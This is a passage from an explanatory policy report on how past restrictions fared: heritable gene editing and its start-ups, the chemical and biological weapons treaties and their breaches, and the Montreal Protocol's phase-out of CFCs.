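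Earlier statements had been less clear. A UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium in 2015, but a 2017 report by the US National Academies accepted that heritable editing might one day be right for some serious diseases and called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. A scientist who wanted to go ahead could read the 2017 report as encouragement.

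Governments never adopted the 2019 plan as a binding agreement. In 2021 the World Health Organization published a voluntary governance framework that proposed a registry of trials and a confidential way to report malpractice, two measures that address weaknesses the He Jiankui case exposed. The framework's drafters wanted a review after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that none had appeared by the end of 2025.

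### Private money since 2025

In 2025 several American companies raised money to try again, this time openly. NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) reported on one in New York, Manhattan Genomics (first called Manhattan Project). Its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, planned to work on mice, then primates, then human embryos, and said they would edit only to prevent disease. The company closed in March 2026 after the founders fell out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin was testing its repair method on cells by September.

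Harrington's California company, Preventive, raised about $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another Californian company, Bootstrap Bio, was seeking money in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Bootstrap Bio is more open about its interest in enhancement, and asks on its website why only the tall should have access to tall genes.

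Three gene and cell therapy organisations responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium: the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Tim Hunt, the alliance's chief executive, told NPR that heritable editing was "a terrible solution in search of a problem". These groups also have a stake in the outcome, because a scandal over edited babies could damage the business of treating patients.

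Producing gene-edited babies may take far less time than understanding the risks. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a year or two to produce babies, but he could not show that they were healthy. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely, in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, thinks a careful company would first need to do extensive work on embryos in dishes, then produce a large number of healthy edited macaques.

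The taboo on gene-edited babies has probably weakened more than the law has. So far private money has mostly paid for laboratory work that the rules never prohibited, but it has also attracted people with established reputations. Preventive's advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University. The groups that claimed to be cloning people in the early 2000s attracted nobody comparable. Amato wants the work to start with serious disease and worries that some of the companies are naive.

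The companies have also looked for ways around the rider. Manhattan Genomics lobbied to revise it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use unapproved treatments. Legislators wrote most of those laws for gravely ill people, and an embryo in a dish seems unlikely to qualify. Patents are another obstacle, because the Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes, though that would not stop someone willing to infringe.

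Going abroad looks easier. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio's chief executive has talked about trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Three-person IVF is a precedent. In this procedure, a doctor puts the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit her faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). The FDA rider blocks this procedure too. In 2016 a New York doctor announced that his team had gone to Mexico to do it and that a boy had been born. An investigation by the news outlet STAT in late 2026 found that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely. The American restriction moved the practice to less regulated places, where doctors went on to sell it for purposes with little evidence behind them, and the same could easily happen with edited embryos.

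A government could also officially allow heritable editing. South Africa's health department issued research ethics guidelines in 2024 that listed conditions for it, and Baylis and other critics saw this as a step towards allowing it. Lawyers disagree about whether the country's National Health Act forbids it anyway. Participants in a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria, which Wits University reported on in November 2026, were still discussing whether heritable editing could ever be acceptable.

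### Embryo screening as a substitute

Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can do so without editing, by having IVF, testing the embryos and transferring a healthy one. If both parents each carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only in people with two faulty copies, about three embryos in four will be healthy. Editing has a clear advantage only when every embryo would be affected, for example when both parents have the disease.

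Such couples are very rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit the description, and even that was probably too high. There is a real need in India, where the National Academies estimate there are perhaps 200 such couples for the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and in sub-Saharan Africa, where there are possibly thousands for sickle cell disease, but the start-ups are not in those places.

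Amato would eventually extend editing to couples with only a few embryos. If one parent has a single faulty copy of a gene and one copy is enough to cause disease, each embryo has a 50% chance of being affected, so a woman with two embryos has a one in four chance that both are. Editing could spare her several rounds of IVF. But doctors inject CRISPR at or soon after fertilisation and can test the embryos only days later, so they would have to edit all of them, including the healthy ones.

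Screening is therefore a very good substitute for editing when the aim is to prevent disease. This has probably helped the prohibition a great deal, because few patients have a strong reason to demand that governments lift it. But screening also leaves the companies with a small medical market. Berry told the Berkeley conference that heritable editing is "only for enhancement", arguing that screening already deals with nearly all the disease. Screening is much less useful for enhancement, because parents can choose only among the gene combinations in their embryos.

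Nobody can yet deliver that either. Intelligence depends on many genes, most with tiny effects, and experts doubt that editing could change it much. Public opinion is also unfavorable. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The prohibition will face a harder test if someone finds edits that reliably make children taller or more intelligent, because far more than a dozen couples a year would want them.

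## How far did the bans on chemical and biological weapons work?

The bans on chemical and biological weapons are harder to enforce than the laws on cloning and gene editing, because the most likely offenders are governments rather than scientists and clinics. The bans have a mixed record. The states that declared stockpiles of chemical weapons had destroyed them all by 2023, and no army since 1918 has used gas on the scale of the First World War. But Syria hid part of its arsenal and used it, several Western governments believe that Russia did the same, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing a treaty that banned such weapons.

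### From The Hague to Geneva

In 1899, when no army had a working gas shell, states at a peace conference in The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise did not cover research or production. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy trenches. Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain and France soon replied with gas of their own, and by 1918 the armies had used roughly 124,000 tonnes of chlorine, phosgene, mustard gas and other agents. Historians usually put gas casualties at about 1.3 million, of whom some 90,000 died.

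The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of all poisonous gases, however an army delivered them, but it did not ban possession. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first, so the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. A state that doubted its enemies' promises had good reason to keep a stockpile. Research also continued. German chemists looking for insecticides discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War.

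The main European armies all had gas in the Second World War and did not use it against one another. But Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas many times in China, where soldiers had few masks and no gas to fire back. Fear of retaliation probably restrained armies more than the Geneva Protocol did.

Iraq fits the same pattern. It had joined the protocol in 1931, but from 1983 it used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iran, whose troops were poorly protected. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands. UN investigators had confirmed the use of gas by 1984, but the Security Council condemned it without imposing sanctions, largely because many governments preferred Iraq to Iran. According to a tribute in CBW Magazine (2025) to the victims of Sardasht, an Iranian town that Iraq bombed with mustard gas in 1987,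 such atrocities prompted countries to act together. The end of the Cold War mattered at least as much, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Diplomats finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, states began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It was much harder to write than the Geneva Protocol because it banned making and holding the weapons, and ordinary industry needs many of the same chemicals. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, but factories also use it to make plastics. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water.

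The drafters' solution was the *general purpose criterion*. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas and domestic riot control. Chlorine in a waterworks tank is therefore legal, but chlorine in a cylinder that a helicopter drops on a town is a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers poisons that were unknown when the treaty was written.

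The death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in an Arctic prison in February 2024 has tested this definition. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Russia denied poisoning him and argued that epibatidine fell outside the Convention, as Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports. According to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, Russia's representative thought that only the treaty on biological weapons applied to toxins.

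Fernando Arias was then head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate that the Convention created in The Hague. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he answered that any toxic chemical used to harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. His argument is the stronger one, because the Convention's own list of the most dangerous chemicals includes ricin and saxitoxin, which living things also produce. Arias added that chemists had made epibatidine since the 1990s in search of new painkillers, but gave up because the useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. A treaty that banned only known weapons would probably not have covered epibatidine.

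Inspectors cannot see intent, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, or *schedules*, which determine what companies must declare and what inspectors visit. The schedules do not limit what counts as a weapon.

| Schedule | Peaceful uses | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or none | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | A state may hold one tonne at most, for research, medicine or protection |
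| 2 | Some, on a modest scale | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | Larger producers and users declare their output and accept inspections; no trade with states outside the treaty |
| 3 | Large | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin (a farm fumigant) | Larger producers declare their output and accept inspections; buyers outside the treaty must promise peaceful use |

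Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 in earlier years, and 130 of the 200 were at plants of this kind. Thousands of plants are open to inspection, so most are rarely inspected. States must declare which riot control agents, such as tear gas, they hold, but they do not have to accept regular inspections of their stocks, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

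The treaty has a stronger tool, the *challenge inspection*. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state may shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect. Greengarden (2020) considered a challenge inspection against Syria in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. An accuser risks finding nothing, exposing its intelligence sources and being challenged in return.

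States have instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Britain, Germany and Ukraine. A real challenge inspection might also run into problems at the start, because in May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

### 72,304 tonnes

The clearest success is disarmament. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a sarin rocket, on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2023). That is more than half the weight of all the gas used in the First World War. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, notes that eight states had declared these stocks. Most belonged to Russia, which finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States. Both missed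 the original 2007 deadline and the extended 2012 one.

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical weapons and security threats* ranks the Convention among the most successful disarmament treaties, but the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent include only what governments chose to declare.

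### The breaches

The best-known chemical attack by a private group came before the Convention took effect. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, punctured plastic bags of sarin with umbrellas on Tokyo underground trains. More than a dozen people died and thousands needed treatment. The cult had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own factory, yet its sarin was impure and its method of spreading it was crude. Japan ratified the Convention within six months of the attack. The treaty's main defence against such groups is its requirement that member states make chemical weapons a crime under their own laws.

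Syria committed the most serious breach by a member. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to ship out and destroy. But government forces kept using chemical weapons, mainly chlorine. An attack on Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people, and OPCW investigators later found the government responsible, according to the UK government's *Use of Chemical Weapons in Douma, Syria* (2023). The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after that attack, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights.

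OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but they could not learn how much it had left out while Bashar al-Assad was in power. After he fell in December 2024, documents and interviews confirmed that his officials had deliberately misled the inspectors. More than 100 places may have been involved in the programme. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in Syria's declarations were still unresolved.

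The work in Syria has remained difficult even with a friendly government. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the new authorities to keep the cylinders there, but when they arrived in January 2026, they found that the cylinders had been sent to a scrapyard a month earlier. In August 2026, however, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)), the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

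Other governments have used nerve agents for assassination. In 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and the United States blamed North Korea. In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained it. Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020. Britain and its allies blamed Russia for all three Novichok poisonings, and Russia denied responsibility.

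The Salisbury attack came only months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Western countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1. The five governments that accused Russia over epibatidine also worry that Russia did not destroy all its chemical weapons.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is mostly about tear gas. The Convention lets police use it on crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers who are attacked with gas cannot tell what it is and may retaliate with something worse. Such attacks were not widespread in 2022. They increased after Russia failed to win quickly, and its army received a new type of gas grenade at the end of 2023, according to the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to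 the OPCW, 2026). Ukraine (2025) counted 9,905 cases by June 2025, with 2,591 soldiers seeking medical care. The count was 14,000 by November 2026, according to *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026).

These figures come from one side in the war, but they have some independent support. The OPCW has published three reports on samples from the front line, and each time two laboratories working independently found the tear gas CS. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and OPCW experts checked that nobody had tampered with them since. The OPCW did not name who fired the grenades, because Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemical.

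In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russian troops also commonly used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). The public cannot check the intelligence behind this finding.

Ukraine has since investigated a 2024 tear gas attack itself and blamed Russian troops. The OPCW accepted Ukraine's method of handling evidence. Russia's envoy called part of the evidence a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia has made accusations of its own, and Arias said in March 2026 that allegations against both sides were growing.

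The response has been weak. Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander, as Chemistry World reported, and in November 2026 the EU and 34 countries called on the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. But the OPCW's members have given its staff standing authority to do so only in Syria. Anywhere else, the members would have to decide case by case, and Russia would fight the decision. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalties through the OPCW (FDD 2026).

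### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came first, in 1972, and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, an early version of the general purpose criterion. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

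Diplomats accepted a biological weapons ban without strict verification partly because they thought few states would want to cheat. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, and President Nixon's advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Britain had argued that a biological ban could go ahead without the strict checks a chemical one would need. Both governments misjudged the Soviet Union, which violated the ban.

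Within two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, where they worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus. The civilian cover was plausible because equipment for making biological weapons can also make vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials were suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could force them to let investigators in.

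Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, revealed the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to inspect one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before outsiders had seen Russia's military laboratories.

Defensive research, which the treaty allows, carries a risk. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. Making such weapons from scratch is harder. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill.

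### How much credit do the inspectors deserve?

Weak demand explains much of the restraint on chemical weapons. Gas caused only about one in a hundred military deaths in the First World War. Masks protect well against it, the wind can blow it back onto the attackers, and troops who attack through it must wear clumsy suits. Since then, governments have used gas on a large scale almost only against people who were poorly protected and unable to reply in kind, such as Ethiopian soldiers, Kurdish villagers and Syrian families in cellars.

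Russian troops in Ukraine use gas mainly to support other weapons. Ukraine attributes only three deaths directly to it, according to the Dutch ministry, but the gas forces soldiers out of cover, exposing them to shells and bullets. The US State Department gave the same explanation in 2024 (South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*).

Chemical weapons still had some use for the United States and Russia, which kept nearly 70,000 tonnes of them into the 1990s, many to deter the other side from using its own. Neither wanted to disarm first, but both could disarm if each knew that the other was doing so. OPCW inspectors at the destruction plants provided that assurance, which was probably their most important contribution. Some of the weapons would have been destroyed anyway. In 1985, years before the treaty, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile because the weapons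 were old and some were leaking.

Inspectors have been much worse at finding what a government hides, though even in Syria they removed most of Assad's capacity to make sarin in bulk. His forces then relied mainly on chlorine, which is far less deadly. The Soviet Union, which faced no inspections, gave up nothing and expanded its biological weapons programme. This comparison favours inspection, but inspectors might well have missed Biopreparat, since it is much harder to tell whether a vaccine factory is making weapons than to recognise a stack of shells.

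Low military value is a weaker explanation for restraint with biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted their usefulness, but American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a few aircraft could infect people across thousands of square kilometres. Having nuclear weapons made it easier for the United States to give up biological ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. However, Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones.

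Yet no government has carried out a confirmed large biological attack since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, so the likely reasons are the danger to the attacker's own people, the threat of retaliation and the taboo against such weapons.

The bans on possession did something that neither taboo nor weak demand could: they let inspectors act before an attack, provided they know where to look. Syria's 42 hidden bombs violated the Chemical Weapons Convention even in storage, whereas finding them would not have proved a violation of the Geneva Protocol, which banned only use.

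## How were CFCs withdrawn after they had spread everywhere?

By the 1980s most refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries contained CFCs, so it was too late to restrict their development. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut production in stages, and it worked. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, its members have phased out 99.5% of the substances that damage the ozone layer. The treaty was well designed, but it was also easier to carry out than most restrictions because industry found it could replace CFCs at a modest cost.

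### What CFCs were for and how they destroy ozone

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could poison the household. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist who worked for General Motors, found that CFCs, which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, cooled just as well and were neither toxic nor flammable. The chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel the contents of spray cans, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean circuit boards.

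CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them last for decades and drift into the stratosphere. The ozone layer there, between about 15 and 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. At that height ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The chlorine takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then combines with the one the chlorine took, freeing the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a less reactive compound.

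The damage is far worse over Antarctica. Ice clouds form there in the dark winter and turn the less reactive chlorine compounds back into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in September, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at some heights within weeks.

### From a warning to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in 1974 that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any loss, and the industry disputed the theory. Cuts began with spray cans because they used about half of American CFCs and people could easily do without them. Many shoppers stopped buying them before any law banned them. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, and the European Community made a smaller cut.

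World production fell for a few years, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. By 1986 it had reached roughly a million tonnes a year. National bans on one use had delayed the growth but not reversed it, and it is hard to see what could have reversed it without a treaty.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had been falling steeply every spring. The cause was still in dispute when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The negotiators relied mainly on Molina and Rowland's theory and on computer forecasts. Results from research flights into the ozone hole convinced most scientists that chlorine was responsible only after the protocol was signed.

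Even so, the treaty came decades after the damage began. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, a 2026 paper, estimates that instruments as good as today's satellites could first have detected the damage in the late 1950s, high above the tropics. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. By the time anyone knew about the harm, whole industries depended on the chemicals, which is the usual form of the Collingridge dilemma.

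### How the Montreal Protocol works

The original treaty froze CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required members to halve them by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. They could move quickly because the treaty lets a large majority tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification.

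The treaty caps each country's production and its consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It limits supply because measuring the gas that escapes from every old refrigerator would be impossible. If the treaty had capped only production, countries without factories might have run short, since producers would probably have served their home customers first.

The formula in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* also weights each chemical by its *ozone-depleting potential*, the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines production to exclude any amount that a factory destroys or uses as *feedstock*, the raw material for another chemical.

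Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 6,000 tonnes of CFC-113, and turns 1,000 tonnes of the CFC-113 into other chemicals. It also exports 3,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-115.

| Chemical | Ozone-depleting potential | Production that counts (tonnes) | Imports (tonnes) | Exports (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
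| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 14,000 | 600 | 3,000 |

The country's consumption is 14,000 + 600 − 3,000 = 11,600 weighted tonnes. If it consumed 14,500 in 1986, it has made exactly the 20% cut that the original schedule required from 1993. To halve its 1986 consumption, it must cut another 4,350 tonnes, to 7,250. Giving up CFC-113 as a cleaning fluid would cut 4,000 of those tonnes, and the treaty lets the country decide whether to do so.

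The treaty also used this formula to put pressure on countries that stayed out. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. If the 3,000 tonnes in the example went to a non-member, the country's consumption would be 14,600 tonnes, far over its limit. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As membership grew, a country that hoped to profit by staying out would have had fewer customers.

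Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten more years, until 2010, to phase them out. In 1990 members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers on its executive committee, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and three UN agencies among those that carry out its projects. China and India joined the treaty only after members had agreed on the fund, which suggests that money mattered more to them than the threat to their trade. South Korea, which depended on exports and received little help, was probably more worried about trade. Every country has now joined. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

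Some uses remained legal. Members could approve production for an *essential use*, one that was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no workable alternative. Most of these exemptions were for asthma inhalers. CFCs used as feedstock for other chemicals were exempt from the caps because the drafters assumed that almost none would escape.

### Did the substitutes come before the rules?

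DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. In the 1970s it disputed the science and promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence became convincing. It also looked for substitutes, but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 the company told regulators that it could have substitutes in about five years if rules made them worth selling. The American industry's lobby group backed international limits the same year because it feared that the United States would otherwise act alone and leave the market to European competitors.

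The timing of DuPont's decisions does not quite fit the idea that it supported the treaty because it had a product waiting. In early March 1988, almost six months after the treaty was signed, its chief executive refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It did expect to profit from the change, since few companies could afford to develop the replacements, which would sell for several times the price of CFCs.

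Whether the substitutes existed beforehand depends on the use.

| Use | Main replacements | Ready by 1987? |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Butane and similar gases, pumps, roll-on sticks | Yes, and usually cheaper |
| Cleaning electronics | Water, solvents from citrus peel, soldering that needs no cleaning | Mostly no; manufacturers developed them within a few years |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a, a similar gas without chlorine | Chemists knew the compound, but nobody made it in bulk |
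| Insulating foam | HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and later pentane | Partly |
| Asthma inhalers | HFC gases, dry powder | Partly; dry-powder inhalers were on sale, but the first with HFC gas arrived in the mid-1990s |

Spray cans were the only large use of CFCs for which substitutes were clearly available before the rules. For most other uses the rules came first, though industry had already told the negotiators that substitutes were feasible. As the caps tightened, CFCs became scarce and expensive, which gave companies a reason to spend money on alternatives that they had not seen before. More than a dozen rival producers shared the cost of testing the new compounds for toxicity, and new American cars had switched to HFC-134a by 1994.

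The treaty's members kept approving CFCs for inhalers for about two decades, because dry powder did not suit every patient and the HFC versions were slow to arrive. If CFCs had been as hard to replace in refrigeration, the treaty would probably have had a very large exemption for that too. At least in this case, the prospect of a substitute seems to have been necessary for the restriction, though the restriction brought the substitute to market.

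The replacements were also harmful. HCFCs still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs, so members had to phase them out too. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, members agreed to cut HFCs as well, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### Smuggling in the 1990s

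Rich countries stopped making new CFCs for ordinary uses in 1996, but developing countries could still make them legally, and Russia missed its deadline. Tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. Topping one up with smuggled gas cost much less than converting it, and an American tax on CFCs widened the gap.

The treaty made smuggling easier by leaving trade in recycled CFCs uncapped. Recycled gas is chemically identical to new gas, so smugglers labelled new gas as recycled. Others declared that a shipment was passing through Miami on its way abroad, then sold it in Florida. Customs officers there reportedly considered CFCs the most lucrative contraband after cocaine. Estimates of worldwide smuggling in the mid-1990s ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, or 1% to 2% of world production a decade earlier.

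In 1997 members agreed that every country must license imports and exports of these chemicals, which made it possible to compare one country's records with another's. Russia closed its last plants in 2000 with foreign money. Demand also fell on its own as the old cars were scrapped.

### The CFC-11 nobody reported

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, the main gas for blowing foam, since 2006. Old foam still leaked it, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster. In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. Three separate measuring systems run by NOAA, the American agency for weather and oceans, showed the slowdown.

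The team checked whether new emissions were the reason. Most industry is in the northern hemisphere and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a new source in the north should widen the difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres. That difference had grown by 50%. Evidence also came from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, where autumn winds bring air from East Asia. From 2013, CFC-11 readings there began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from the region.

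A simple model of the atmosphere gave an increase in CFC-11 emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, from an earlier level of about 54,000 tonnes a year. Changes in the winds could account for up to half of the increase, but in the team's simulations they could not explain the widening difference between the hemispheres. Old foam was an unlikely source because its leak rate would have had to double, and emissions were falling in the United States, where much of the foam was. The most plausible explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 again.

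Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show where the extra CFC-11 came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan that take readings many times a day. Readings jump when the wind has crossed a polluted area. The team used computer models of the weather to trace that air back and work out which map of emissions best fitted thousands of readings. As the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth, eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which more than doubled its emissions. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other likely sources.

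In 2018, an on-the-ground investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The Chinese government then carried out inspections and tightened enforcement.

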